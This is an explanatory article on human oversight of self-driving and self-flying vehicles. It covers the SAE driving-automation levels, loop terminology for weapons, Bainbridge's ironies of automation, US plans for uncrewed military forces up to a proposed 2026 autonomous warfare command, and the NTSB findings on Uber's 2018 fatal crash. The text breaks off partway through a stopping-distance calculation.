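# Human oversight of self-driving and self-flying vehicles, civilian and military

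## What passes from the pilot to the machine

Human oversight of self-driving and self-flying vehicles is the work that people still do once a machine does some or all of the driving or flying. The vehicles include cars, trucks, delivery drones, airliners and combat aircraft. Some carry a driver or pilot who has handed part of the job to the machine. Others are uncrewed, meaning that no driver or pilot is on board. Someone may steer an uncrewed vehicle remotely, or it may steer itself. This work predates driverless taxis. Airliners have carried autopilots since the 1930s, and air forces have flown aircraft from the ground for decades.

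Everyday words for these machines blur who does what. The standard vocabulary for automated driving on roads is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. It comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries, whose committee declined to use "autonomous" or "unmanned". "Autonomous" obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help, and people use "unmanned" both for a vehicle that a distant driver steers and for an empty one that steers itself. The committee also discouraged saying that a driver "has control", because the word has different meanings in engineering and law. It is safer to divide the job into parts and ask who or what does each one.

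### The parts of the job

SAE International uses J. A. Michon's 1985 division of driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is planning whether to go, when, where and by which route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding to overtake. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering and braking without thinking. Tactical and operational effort both depend on perception, such as noticing and recognising a cyclist or a red light. Someone or something must also handle failures, and somebody has to answer for the result. A driver or pilot does all of this and also chooses the mission.

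Suppose a van takes medicine from a depot to a house across town, and its driver follows a route and order of stops chosen by software. The software does most of the strategic work, but the van has no driving automation on the SAE scale because the scale leaves strategy out. If the van gains a feature that holds its lane and its distance from the car in front, steering passes to the machine, but the driver still has to watch the road. In a driverless van that serves only the city centre, the machine also takes over perception, manoeuvring and the handling of failures. If a sensor breaks, the van pulls over and parks. People at the depot still check that the van is fit to drive, send it out, repair it and deal with the police if it blocks a street.

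With drones, the pilot's tasks pass to the machine in a different order. A person cannot adjust four rotors fast enough to keep a small drone level, so a flight computer does that from the start, even when a pilot chooses every turn with a joystick. Next, the pilot may draw the route on a map and let the software follow it. Watching for other aircraft can remain a human job long after the software has taken over the steering.

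Failures are harder to handle in the air. A van can usually stop where it is, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives an aircraft in flight as its example of a process that somebody must stabilise because nobody can simply shut it down. If the data connection between a drone and its pilot drops, which operators call a lost link, the pilot can do nothing. Even a drone that otherwise depends on a person for every turn therefore needs a programmed response, such as flying home or landing at a chosen spot.

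### Steering, advising and watching from a distance

A person who is not on board may be doing any of several jobs, and the differences between those jobs matter most when the link fails or time is short.

In remote piloting, or remote driving on the road, a person elsewhere steers continuously over a data link. SAE International does not count this as automation, because a person is still driving. If the link drops, nobody is controlling the vehicle.

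In remote assistance, much less passes from the person to the vehicle. When the vehicle meets a situation its software cannot manage, it sends a request, and a person elsewhere supplies information or suggests a path. The vehicle still does all of its own steering and braking. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around roadworks. If the link is lost, the vehicle is left waiting for an answer, which is inconvenient and sometimes obstructs traffic, but it can still brake for a pedestrian.

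Under supervision, the machine is in control while a person watches and may intervene. SAE International uses the term only for drivers using the simpler assistance features, and it covers both watching and responding. Aviation and the armed forces use it more loosely, for example for one operator monitoring several drones. Under full delegation, a person sets the task and the machine carries it out, handling any failures itself. Someone must still decide beforehand that the machine is fit for the task.

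### The driving levels

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving. The 2021 edition remains SAE International's most recent.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
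| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | None by design |

Operating limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the roads, places, weather, speeds and hours a system is designed for. SAE International gives the example of a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a warehouse 30 miles away, along one prescribed route and only in daylight. Limits usually depend on what the technology can do, though a company may also set them for business reasons.

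Fallback brings the vehicle to safety when the automation fails or reaches its limits, often by making a stable stop, on the shoulder if there is one. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its limits but may need a person for the fallback. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person resumes control. That person need not watch the road. SAE International asks only that they be receptive, as people are when they notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it. If nobody responds, the vehicle may have a last resort, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on. A Level 4 system must reach safety unaided, so its passenger may sleep. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains this difference between the levels in plain language, separating trips on which a person must drive when prompted "in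 order to maintain safety" from those on which the prompt concerns only reaching the destination.

An automation level describes what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, and SAE International acknowledges that no complete set of tests could verify it. A prototype designed for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to grab the wheel. The level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one car can offer Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 in a car park. Buyers and regulators can learn little from a level without knowing the feature's operating limits, and a higher level need not mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

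The scale has also expanded to catch up with practice. It began as shared terminology for the technology itself. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), later editions added human roles, then fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

J3016 covers only road vehicles, and its approach does not suit aircraft well. Its safe end state is a stopped vehicle, which an aircraft reaches only by landing. Its levels describe the role of one user of one feature, whereas an airliner has two pilots and a controller on the radio. Aviation rules therefore depend on other factors, including the size of the crew, whether a drone's operator can see it, and who is on the ground below. A single level would also be misleading for a whole military mission, because an aircraft may fly itself and share the search for targets with an operator while a person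 alone controls the firing of weapons, and this division may change between take-off and attack. For weapons, US policy depends mainly on whether a person or the machine selects the target.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military systems more often describe a person's place in a loop, the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

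With a person in the loop, the medicine drone hovers over the garden until someone approves the drop. With a person on the loop, it lowers the box unless someone presses stop. When everything works, the two arrangements look alike, with the same person at the same screen. The default matters when the link fails or the person looks away, because the first drone keeps its box and the second still lowers it, which could injure a child below.

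Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued for dropping "loop" terms, such as a human "in the loop", for weapons. He has a stake in the matter, since he worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons in 2023. He says the terms imply continuous human oversight of each engagement, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. He gives the example of a missile with computer vision in an air battle where communications are down. A commander has authorised the use of force, and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target that fits. Nobody can overrule it after launch. In Horowitz's view, an accountable person has made the decision just as with today's radar-guided missiles, and the only difference is a smarter seeker. He also thinks that officials confuse the operator's loop, around a single shot, with the commander's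 loop, around the whole operation, where a responsible person is always present. He prefers the term "human judgement", meaning an informed human decision before anyone uses force. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, for which US policy promises a human "in the loop", wording he finds awkward but defensible.

His older example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships. A person normally directs it. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than anyone could. A commander decides whether to authorise the gun's use and the operator decides when to make it automatic, but neither chooses which missiles it then shoots at.

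Horowitz is right that a person's approval of each shot was never a general feature of war. An artillery shell, for example, cannot be recalled once fired. But with his imagined missile, more of the work of identifying the target happens after the last human decision, so the commander's judgement is only as good as their forecast of what the seeker will encounter. Horowitz comes close to granting this with his rule of thumb that autonomous weapons are easier to accept the "cleaner" the battlefield is. By that rule, enemy ships and aircraft make a plausible case, and a tank among varied targets on land makes a poor one. The loop terms remain useful for asking whether anyone can still stop a particular strike, a narrower question that "judgement" leaves open.

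### Bainbridge's ironies

Keeping a person in or on the loop helps only if that person can do the job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic reasons to doubt that they can in a five-page paper that deals mainly with industrial plants but includes some examples from the flight deck.

Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that the designers may have done little to support. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it goes wrong.

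Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent long enough watching may have become a novice. An operator who is out of practice also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. These problems arise just when the process is behaving strangely and needs better handling than usual.

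The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once after a long period of automatic control has very little information to work from. An automatic controller can even hide a problem by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot that keeps correcting for ice on a wing may hand over an aircraft that is already close to stalling.

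Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, checking its decisions as it makes them is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". At best the monitor can judge whether the results look acceptable.

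She saw a continuing role for operators, who could keep in practice by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or by using simulators, though no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the system. The most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training, because the work itself no longer provides practice.

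The structure of Bainbridge's argument fits the driving levels uncomfortably well, although she reasoned from other people's studies and measured no drivers, and a motorist does not need half an hour to understand a road. Researchers have since measured drivers' attention and takeover times directly. Level 2 requires a driver to watch a machine that is nearly always right, and Level 3 requires someone who has stopped watching to take over within seconds. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. Drone operators who have never flown an aircraft lack the equivalent manual experience.

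A later paper, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), applies the point to the discipline that studies operators. Specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability and use training, procedures and automation to suppress it, but few of these remedies would work without people who adapt when the procedure does not fit. Bainbridge had similarly remarked on employers who train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

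### Who is responsible

When something goes wrong, people ask who was responsible, and they may mean three different things.

Responsibility for the task depends on who was supposed to do what. For road vehicles, the system's design and the instructions to the user determine this, whatever the user actually does. SAE International still considers someone who ignores traffic while cruise control holds the speed to be the driver. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 system is still responsible for answering a takeover request.

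Legal responsibility means being held to account by a court or regulator, through a fine, damages, prosecution or loss of a licence. It need not fall on whoever controls the vehicle. A legislature can make a company responsible for driving that no employee did, or make a person in the front seat responsible for a machine's mistake. SAE International stresses that its roles are technical, and that words such as "driver" and "operator" may mean something else in law.

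Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. People usually blame someone only if that person knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have done something about it. Bainbridge's argument bears on this condition. Suppose the driver of the medicine van has watched a nearly faultless system for two hours, looks up a second late and hits a pedestrian. Watching the system was the driver's job, and a court may well convict. But it is much less clear that the driver deserves most of the blame if the employer assigned a job that people cannot do.

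The same gap exists for military aircraft. Horowitz holds that the commander who authorises an autonomous aircraft's mission is accountable for the force it uses. On this view, a military court should call the commander. But if the aircraft attacks an airliner because of a software fault that no test had revealed, the commander may have taken every reasonable care, and the moral question then concerns the people who built, tested and approved the aircraft.

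## The US plan of 2001 for a force one-third uncrewed

In October 2000 the US Congress set the armed forces two goals for unmanned combat vehicles in section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, one of the annual laws in which Congress sets military policy. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), a post on Military.com, quotes the first goal, which was for one-third of the aircraft in the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" to be unmanned by 2010. Deep strike means attacking targets far inside enemy territory, often through air defences, and in 2000 every US aircraft that did this had a crew. The second goal was for one-third of operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015.

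The idea came from the Senate, and an earlier version appears in congressional records as section 217 of the Senate's bill. John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, argued that Americans would no longer accept casualties on the scale of past wars. NATO had just bombed Serbia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. Supporters also expected uncrewed aircraft to cost less, and wanted them to take on the most dangerous missions first, such as destroying the radars and missiles that guard an enemy's airspace.

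Section 220 set a goal but no penalty for missing it. It called for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a tank steered by a soldier in a second vehicle would have counted as much as a tank that steered itself. Counting vehicles with no crew aboard made sense for a law about casualties, but it did not show how many people would have to do the crews' work from elsewhere.

The services met neither target. In 2010 the deep-strike fleet still consisted of crewed bombers and strike fighters. The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, carried missiles, but they are slow propeller aircraft that survive only where the enemy has few air defences. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2012 that uncrewed aircraft made up about a third of all US military aircraft, up from one in twenty in 2005. That count included every drone, and most were Ravens, four-pound scouts that soldiers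 launch by hand.

In 2015, none of the US military's ground combat vehicles were uncrewed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, described thousands of military robots at work in Iraq and Afghanistan, some costing only a few thousand dollars. But the ground robots among them were not combat vehicles. Soldiers steered them remotely to disarm roadside bombs and scout dangerous places.

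### Ground vehicles, from the desert races to 2025

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, used the 2015 target to justify a new way of paying for research. It offered prize money to anyone whose vehicle could complete a course with no driver and no remote control.

| Race | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, about 7 miles |
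| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, four of them within the ten-hour limit | Stanford's Stanley, just under 7 hours |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss, just over 4 hours |

In DARPA's desert races, people did the strategic work and supervised, while the vehicle did the perception, manoeuvring and steering. DARPA gave each team the route as a list of GPS points two hours before the start. In 2005 a roomful of people at Carnegie Mellon spent those two hours refining the path and setting speeds from maps and aerial images. After the start, no team could steer its vehicle, but a DARPA crew followed each one and could stop it by radio.

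The increase from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months was remarkable, and several of the engineers went on to start Google's driverless-car project in 2009. But this progress was weaker evidence that the military could meet its 2015 target. The desert vehicles followed a marked track with nobody in the way. The 2007 vehicles had to handle traffic and junctions, though the other drivers were professionals who knew they were sharing the road with driverless vehicles. A combat vehicle has to cross ground that nobody has surveyed while an enemy tries to destroy it.

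The Army was meanwhile relying on Future Combat Systems, a plan to equip its brigades with new armoured vehicles, drones and ground robots, all sharing one data network. The crewed vehicles would be much lighter than existing tanks, because their crews would see the enemy first and avoid being hit. The robots would include an armed vehicle and a supply carrier. Development began in 2003, and the estimated cost rose from about $92 billion to about $160 billion within three years.

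The Army deferred the armed robot in 2007 to save money. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the crewed vehicles in 2009, after the programme had spent about $18 billion. He objected mainly that their design relied on information instead of armour and did not reflect the damage roadside bombs had done to vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. The supply robot lasted until 2011. The programme required its uncrewed vehicles, crewed vehicles and network to work together, so failures elsewhere could hold back robots that might have been useful alone.

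The Army's next attempt, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, had the narrower aim of scouting and fighting ahead of crewed vehicles. The Army began developing it in the late 2010s in light, medium and heavy versions, and later settled on a single size. In trials, two soldiers controlled each prototype from the back of a converted Bradley troop carrier, one driving and the other handling its sensors and weapon. This took fewer people than a tank's crew of four, but the control vehicle also needed its own driver and commander, and all of these soldiers were still close to the fighting.

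The Army planned to equip its first unit in fiscal 2028. In spring 2025, after choosing a design by the manufacturer Textron, it stopped the programme. Its leaders had begun to doubt the value of an expensive robot that a very cheap drone could destroy. Ten years after the second deadline, the Army had prototypes and experience but no fleet.

### Aircraft and the Pentagon's roadmaps

A stealthy jet without a cockpit was the obvious candidate for meeting the 2010 target. DARPA, the Air Force and the Navy combined their efforts in the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme, which the Pentagon ended in 2006. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber. The Navy continued part of the work as a demonstration, and its X-47B landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013. In 2016 the Navy decided that its first carrier-based drone would mainly refuel crewed fighters.

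The Pentagon's expectations for uncrewed systems loosened over successive roadmaps. In an edition from the early 2000s, the Department of Defense told the services that its goals "should be considered directive" and asked for yearly progress reports on each. But the first goal was only to develop an uncrewed combat aircraft and assess it "for potential fielding", not to make a third of the fleet uncrewed. The department used nearly the same wording in a later edition, by which time the aircraft had become a joint project. In the roadmap for 2007 to 2032, it listed "broad goals" such as better integration and more common equipment, and left methods, metrics and assignments to future editions.

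Congress continued to push for uncrewed systems. In 2006 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that, before developing a new crewed system, the Pentagon should have to certify that an uncrewed one could not do the job. *senators love robots* (2006) quotes the proposal in a somewhat amused tone. The final act kept a version of this preference for uncrewed systems. *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD)*, a paper on how the Pentagon develops and tests uncrewed systems, lists section 220 among the three most important laws affecting investment in them. So the targets shaped research spending and programme justifications, even though they failed as forecasts.

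The Pentagon lacked a plan for building the force that the goal called for. Congress asked its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the Pentagon's approach gave reasonable assurance that new drones would fit into the armed forces. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004) concluded that it did not, because the roadmap fell short of a strategic plan and no office had enough authority to enforce one.

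### The people behind an unmanned aircraft

While the deep-strike jet stalled, the Predator and Reaper became indispensable in Afghanistan and Iraq. They also showed that "unmanned" aircraft can still require a lot of labour. The Air Force counts these aircraft in patrols. Each patrol keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock and needs about four in total, because the others are flying out, flying home or under repair.

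In 2011 the Air Force said that one Predator patrol required 168 people and one Reaper patrol about 180. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people for a mission. This comparison understates the fighter's relative staffing needs, because its mission lasts hours and a patrol lasts all day. Even so, the figures show that operating an aircraft without a pilot on board still took many people.

Only two of them fly the aircraft at any moment, a pilot and a sensor operator who points the camera and guides the missiles. They usually sit in the United States and control the aircraft by satellite. The satellite link adds a delay of a second or more, which is tolerable at altitude but dangerous near a runway, so a second crew at the airfield handles take-off and landing by direct radio. Mechanics also work at the airfield. Many analysts elsewhere watch the video, compare it with other intelligence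 and report what they find.

Much of this work comes from the aircraft's main advantage, its endurance. A Predator could stay up for most of a day, far longer than anyone can concentrate, so crews worked in shifts. Its camera recorded continuously, so analysts also had to be watching at all times. Better sensors add to the analysts' work unless software takes over some of the viewing.

The Air Force struggled to find enough people to operate its drones. Philip Breedlove, its vice chief of staff in 2011, called this the service's biggest staffing problem. The GAO reported in 2014 that drone units had fewer crews than the Air Force considered optimal, and that the service had missed its fiscal 2013 recruiting goal for drone pilots by roughly two-fifths. In 2015 the Pentagon cut daily patrols from 65 to 60 to relieve the strain, although commanders in the field wanted more. The Air Force had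 enough aircraft for those patrols but too few rested crews. In 2020 the GAO found that the service had not fully tracked its progress towards having enough pilots to give units regular time away from combat duty.

Planners had hoped to avoid this by raising what engineers call fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can oversee at once without performance falling. In 2009 the Air Force expected a single pilot eventually to handle several Predators or Reapers. One pilot can do that while the aircraft are crossing empty sky. But if two of them find something at the same moment, the pilot has to neglect one, and a commander who has been promised constant coverage will not accept that. Staffing therefore has to be sufficient for the busiest minutes of a mission, and automation had mostly reduced the crew's work at other times.

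### Planning by levels of autonomy

The roadmaps assumed that more autonomy would solve such problems. Early editions included a ten-step scale of autonomous control, from remotely guided aircraft to fully autonomous swarms, with a curve showing when aircraft should reach each step. According to Gilmore's *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official responsible for uncrewed systems, said that "the roadmap projects an increasing level of autonomy" and that higher levels would open up new missions.

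In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, told it to stop planning by levels of autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board's task force found that these levels encouraged people to treat autonomy as a property of the vehicle, like its top speed. Programmes then concentrated on the computer, even though success depends on how the computer and the people divide the work. The board considered every autonomous system to be under human supervision at some level, just as soldiers are.

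The board also objected that a single level does not show how the work shifts during a mission. A single level leaves out everyone except the operator, although a Reaper's analysts, mechanics and mission commander each deal with different parts of the automation.

The board proposed a framework in which designers decide who does which mental task, how that division changes between mission phases and between ranks, and which trade-offs to accept. For example, more automation may reduce the operator's workload but also their awareness of what is happening. This takes longer than assigning a level, and a roadmap cannot show it as one rising curve. But designers using the framework would have found the staffing problem early, because they would have had to list everyone doing the work, including the people watching the video.

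The argument applies less strongly to SAE International's driving levels, which already depend on who does which task. The Pentagon mistakenly treated levels as milestones, assuming that a higher level meant a more useful force.

### Project Agincourt

By the 2020s the case for uncrewed weapons rested more on cost and numbers than on avoiding casualties, and the war in Ukraine had made it much more persuasive. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to deliver thousands of autonomous air, land and sea systems by August 2025. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the program fell short. Some of the chosen drones were unfinished or only concepts, and in exercises the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles. The Pentagon handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

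The Army was already acting on the expectation that drones would replace crews. In 2024 it cancelled a new scout helicopter after spending billions of dollars on it, and gave the mission to drones. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to cut crewed attack helicopter units and add cheap drone swarms, as Military Times' *SecDef wields axe to brass, HQs, formations to fashion leaner Army* (2025) reported.

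On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. He complained that purchasing was too slow for the pace of change on the battlefield, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He also promised new career paths for people who operate these systems. The speech created only a project to prepare for the command, so the headline of a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, is misleading.

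Hegseth named that project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen defeated armoured French troops. Owen West, head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead it for a year. They are to test a way of buying weapons in which operators, engineers and companies work together in short cycles, and to have the command in place by 1 October 2027. The command would prepare forces from each service for the regional commanders who use them in war, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

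The next day, 1 October, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new Army command for autonomous systems and a single office to buy the most important ones. He asked for priority equipment by fiscal 2028, including robotic artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and machines that clear minefields. He also told the Army to add drone and robotics specialists to every unit that could use them. That is sensible given the experience with the Predator, because uncrewed equipment needs trained people and the order creates posts for them before the equipment arrives.

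Two weeks later General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, chose an existing headquarters to become the new command, under a three-star general. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) listed trials across the Army's large formations. For example, one corps will test an autonomous artillery battery and a company of autonomous boats, and another will test an armoured reconnaissance company. In September, members of Congress from both parties had asked why the Army was returning its experimental drone battalion to ordinary infantry work, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates LaNeve to Lead Army Amid Autonomous Systems Push*. The Army's chief technology officer answered that the battalion had always been temporary.

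### Decisions and proposals

In June 2026, before Hegseth spoke, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill that would authorise a separate command for autonomous systems, as MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reported. Under Section 917, it would be called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review judged it largely similar to Hegseth's plan, with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, but less power to buy equipment. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, wants the command to standardise how all the services use uncrewed systems.

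The president can create a combatant command under existing law and notify Congress afterwards, the lawyers wrote, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander. The independent budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants probably require legislation, as they did for US Special Operations Command in the 1980s. West and Strasiser have prepared for Congress to refuse, writing in a memo of 30 November that without a new law the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

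| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Project Agincourt | Under way |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Mission approved within the Pentagon; the command itself is planned for 1 October 2027 |
| Its commander | Pentagon to send the president a name by 7 January 2027; Senate confirmation needed |
| Its own budget and purchasing powers | Proposed; the Pentagon planned talks with Congress in December |
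| Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command | Proposed in the Senate committee's bill only |
| The Army's new command and purchasing office | Ordered; trials planned |

Funding is the weakest part. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Hegseth said would help launch the command. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the Pentagon put the request in a separate $350 billion spending bill whose passage was already in doubt in October. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'* reported that in November Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen", though he thought about $100 billion for defence might pass. Senate appropriators offered $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone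 defences through the ordinary budget, including an extra $3 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the annual defence bill's prospects uncertain. By early December, support for the command in that bill looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

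Some critics accept the goal but dislike the structure. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project*, citing Defense One, reports that the defence analyst Mark Cancian pointed out that combatant commands normally operate forces. He would prefer an agency that develops drones and passes them to the services, because drone crews have to work closely with the units around them. Others expect duplication. Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* quotes Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, predicting that the Senate's version would act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". That is a real risk given section 220, since a headquarters meant to get uncrewed vehicles adopted has little reason to report that a crewed one would do better.

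### Expectations in 2001 and 2026

Warner and Congress expected uncrewed vehicles to save lives and money, and set the share of the fleet they should make up. Hegseth expects them to win by being cheap and numerous, and his announced deadlines concern a headquarters, its powers and kinds of equipment rather than a share of the fleet. The newer approach is easier to defend, because a fixed share encourages the military to replace crewed vehicles whether or not the replacements are better, and it becomes meaningless when one fleet contains both bombers and four-pound scouts.

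The evidence is also much stronger now. In 2000 nobody had an uncrewed aircraft that could do deep strike or a ground vehicle that could cross a desert alone. By 2026, drones had caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to the Reuters report. That supports buying many small drones quickly, but it is much less relevant to robotic tanks or minefield breaching. Replicator's trouble with coordination and jamming is a reason for caution even about drones.

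Telle's fiscal 2028 deadline is therefore the most similar to those in section 220. Fiscal 2028 ends on 30 September 2028, two years after Hegseth's speech. The list includes combat vehicles, and the Army has failed to field uncrewed ones under two successive programmes.

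## The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing software to drive without human help on routes that the company had mapped in advance. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat. The software did all the driving, and Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software failed, a kind of job that Bainbridge had doubted people could do.

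The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but does not determine legal fault. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's data and on a camera that filmed Vasquez throughout the trip.

### The last six seconds

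The car was a modified Volvo XC90, on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The car scanned for obstacles with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
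| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Classes her as an unknown object that will stay still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, first standing still and then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
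| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, finds it can no longer steer around her, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Switches off as she takes over | Turns the wheel |

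Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software used an object's label to predict where it would go, and each time the label changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg had been walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a new object after each change. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without a crosswalk, because its operators routinely encountered them and trained for them with motorised dummies.

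The software delayed braking because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software waited one second. During that second it rechecked the hazard, and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her. It then braked hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

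Even without the one-second wait, these limits left the software little chance of stopping the car. Braking could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was therefore relying on Vasquez in the situations its software could not handle, but the alert sounded only when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

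### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

Stopping distance is the distance a car travels while the driver reacts plus the distance it travels while braking. The car was moving at 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second. A reasonable assumption for an alert driver's reaction time is 1.5 seconds. Police tests found that this car could slow at 0.92 g on this road, or 29.6 feet per second squared.

- Reaction distance: 64.5 × 1.5 = 97 feet
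- Braking distance: 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) = 70 feet
- Total: 167 feet

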